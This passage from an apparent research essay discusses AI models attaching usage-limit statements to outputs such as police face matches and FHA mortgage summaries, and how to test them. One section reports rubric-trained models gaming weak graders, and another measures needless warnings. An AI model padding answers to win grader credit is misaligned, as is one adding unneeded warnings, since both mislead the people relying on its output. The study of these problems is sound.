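For the fourth step, a label such as "lead only" may not be enough. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a record can settle a legal question about events only if it includes the events' legal category and the relevant relation between them. A log might show that software returned a man's name at two o'clock and that a witness picked him from a lineup at four. To judge whether the witness's choice was independent, a reader also has to know that police held the lineup because of the match. Janssen has planned an experiment with expert panels to test the argument but has not reported results. Ozturk and Aydiner point out that even a complete, signed record can still describe a wrong answer.

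### One face match and one loan file

Suppose a Detroit detective investigating a robbery asks a model to summarise a face match and prepare a lineup. The model estimates a 99% chance that the match is correct. The department has included Detroit's rules in the model's instructions, and they require independent and reliable evidence against a person before a lineup. The file contains none. The model could answer: "This match is a lead only. You need reliable evidence from another source before you show this man's photograph to a witness. The file does not show where he was at the time of the robbery."

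The attached data would identify the rule and its date, list the match as "lead only", and record "independent evidence: none" and "whereabouts: not checked". If the detective later adds a phone record that places the man near the shop, the model can update the last two entries, but the match remains a lead. If the detective then asks the model to correct the spelling in the summary, the model doesn't need to repeat the warning, but the data should stay attached.

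In the second case, an underwriter asks the model to summarise an application for an FHA-insured mortgage. The FHA's scorecard has returned "refer", which sends the application to manual review but cannot be the sole reason to reject it. Debt payments take 45% of the applicant's monthly income, above the level at which the 2025 handbook required compensating factors such as savings. If that version applies, the model could write: "The 'refer' alone is not a reason to refuse this loan. Debt payments are 45% of income, so approval requires compensating factors. The file has no savings statements."

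The data would include the entries "refer: not a sole ground for refusal" and "savings: not checked". The second entry prevents a later system from treating a blank field as proof that the applicant has no savings. If the scorecard had returned "accept", the model would instead have to state that the lender still has to verify the information and check for a recent bankruptcy. If the underwriter only asked what 45% of $6,000 is, the model should just give the number.

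### How to test the procedure

Researchers could test whether a model correctly states what its output may be used for by changing one fact at a time. Raising the confidence in a face match from 60% to 99% should leave the model's statement unchanged, but if researchers keep the same photographs and replace the rule on how the match may be used, the statement should change to fit the new rule. A model that had only learned to add the same sentence to every face match would pass the first test and fail the second.

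Researchers should also count needless warnings. Zhang and colleagues let graders mark a rule as not applicable, and the same label would work here. The test should include many requests that no limit applies to, because even a low error rate on these can produce many needless warnings. If a limit applies to 100 of 1,000 requests and the model wrongly warns on 5% of the other 900, readers will see 45 needless warnings and at most 100 useful ones.

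A third test would have other models summarise each answer over several rounds, then check what remains. Researchers should score the text and the attached data separately, since a summary may keep the words "possible match" while the software drops the record of missing checks. They should also look for changes of meaning, such as "resembles the robber" becoming "identified as the robber".

The most important test of status statements is whether people make better decisions with them. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that appropriate reliance on an AI tool can be measured by how often people accept its correct outputs and how often they catch its incorrect ones. Researchers need both rates. Suppose a model makes 100 loan recommendations, 80 of them right. Without status statements, staff accept 76 of the right ones and catch 4 of the 20 errors. With the statements, they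 accept 60 of the right ones and catch 12 errors. The statements triple the number of errors caught, but correct decisions fall from 80 to 72. The change is worthwhile only if missing an error does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a good recommendation.

To test status statements on face matches, researchers could record whether a detective makes the missing check before requesting a lineup or warrant. Whether the detective accepts or rejects the match would be the wrong measure, because a detective should investigate even a good lead before acting on it. Researchers would need to randomly assign detectives to see a status statement, a general disclaimer or neither. Earlier experiments found that general disclaimers had little effect, so a status statement would have to do clearly better to justify the extra work.

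### When the use or the jurisdiction is unclear

A model often has little information about who is using its answer or where. Someone who uploads two photographs could be a detective, a journalist or a person looking for a lost relative. Models can also easily apply the wrong local rule. Williams cites a New York judge who identified "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings, which may ignore the decisions of the appeal court that governs the case.

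A wrong statement of what an output may be used for could do more harm than no statement. If a model told a Detroit detective that a match and a lineup were enough for an arrest, he could reasonably think he had followed the rules. When the model has no reliable rule to apply, it should ask or give a conditional answer, such as "If you are considering an arrest, check your department's policy first." It can still suggest a useful check, such as comparing heights, because a height difference matters under any policy.

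Naming the check also helps with a weakness of human review that Williams describes. A reviewer can look up a citation in a document, but nothing in the document points to a fact it omits. The statement "whereabouts: not checked" makes one such omission visible. The model can still miss others, so the reviewer should not treat the model's list of checks as complete.

### Boilerplate and false reassurance

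Training against a rubric could make answers longer instead of better. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions, using another model as the grader, then had three stronger models judge the same answers. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

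In about a third of the cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In about a sixth, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. Such details matter in a statement of what an output may be used for. A grader might give full credit to "this is only a lead; investigate further" even though the rubric requires the answer to name the specific missing check. Developers could reduce errors on multi-part criteria by using one criterion for the output's stated use and another for the missing check.

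A better grader only partly solved the problem. The stronger judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but the original model when they didn't. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Developers should therefore also ask experts who have not seen the rubric which answers they would rather use.

Another risk is that readers may come to depend on good status statements. If a model flags nearly every face match as a lead, a detective may take the occasional unflagged match for an identification. In the year to March 2026, about 215,600 police face searches in the UK returned a possible match. A model that flagged 98% of those results as leads would have left about 4,300 unflagged. When a model names one missing check, readers may also assume that it has done the others.

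### Limits built into the surrounding software

Ordinary software can apply a fixed rule every time. If every face match may be used only as a lead, a program can print that on each report without relying on a language model to include it. The program can also block a warrant application that includes a match until the officer enters independent evidence, and log any attempt to get around the block. A sentence in the model's answer can't enforce the rule, because the officer can ignore it.

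Software is worse at judging what someone enters. An officer could satisfy the warrant form by entering a lineup that police held because of the match, just as officers using Axon's report-writing tool can delete its blanks instead of filling them in. A strict block can delay a justified arrest in an emergency, so the form would need an exception that a named supervisor approves and later has to explain. The software also cannot control text that an officer copies into an email.

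A language model can read details that a form cannot interpret. It could compare the date and origin of each piece of evidence and warn that the lineup came from the face search. It can also help people outside any institution, for whom nobody has built a form, such as the patient asking about ibuprofen. But it will sometimes miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

A police department could therefore let the software enforce the fixed rule and use the model to look for problems in the evidence. The form would require independent evidence whether or not the model had raised a concern. If the model flagged evidence as coming from the match, the software would send the application to a supervisor instead of rejecting it automatically. The supervisor should also review a random sample of unflagged applications to catch problems the model missed.
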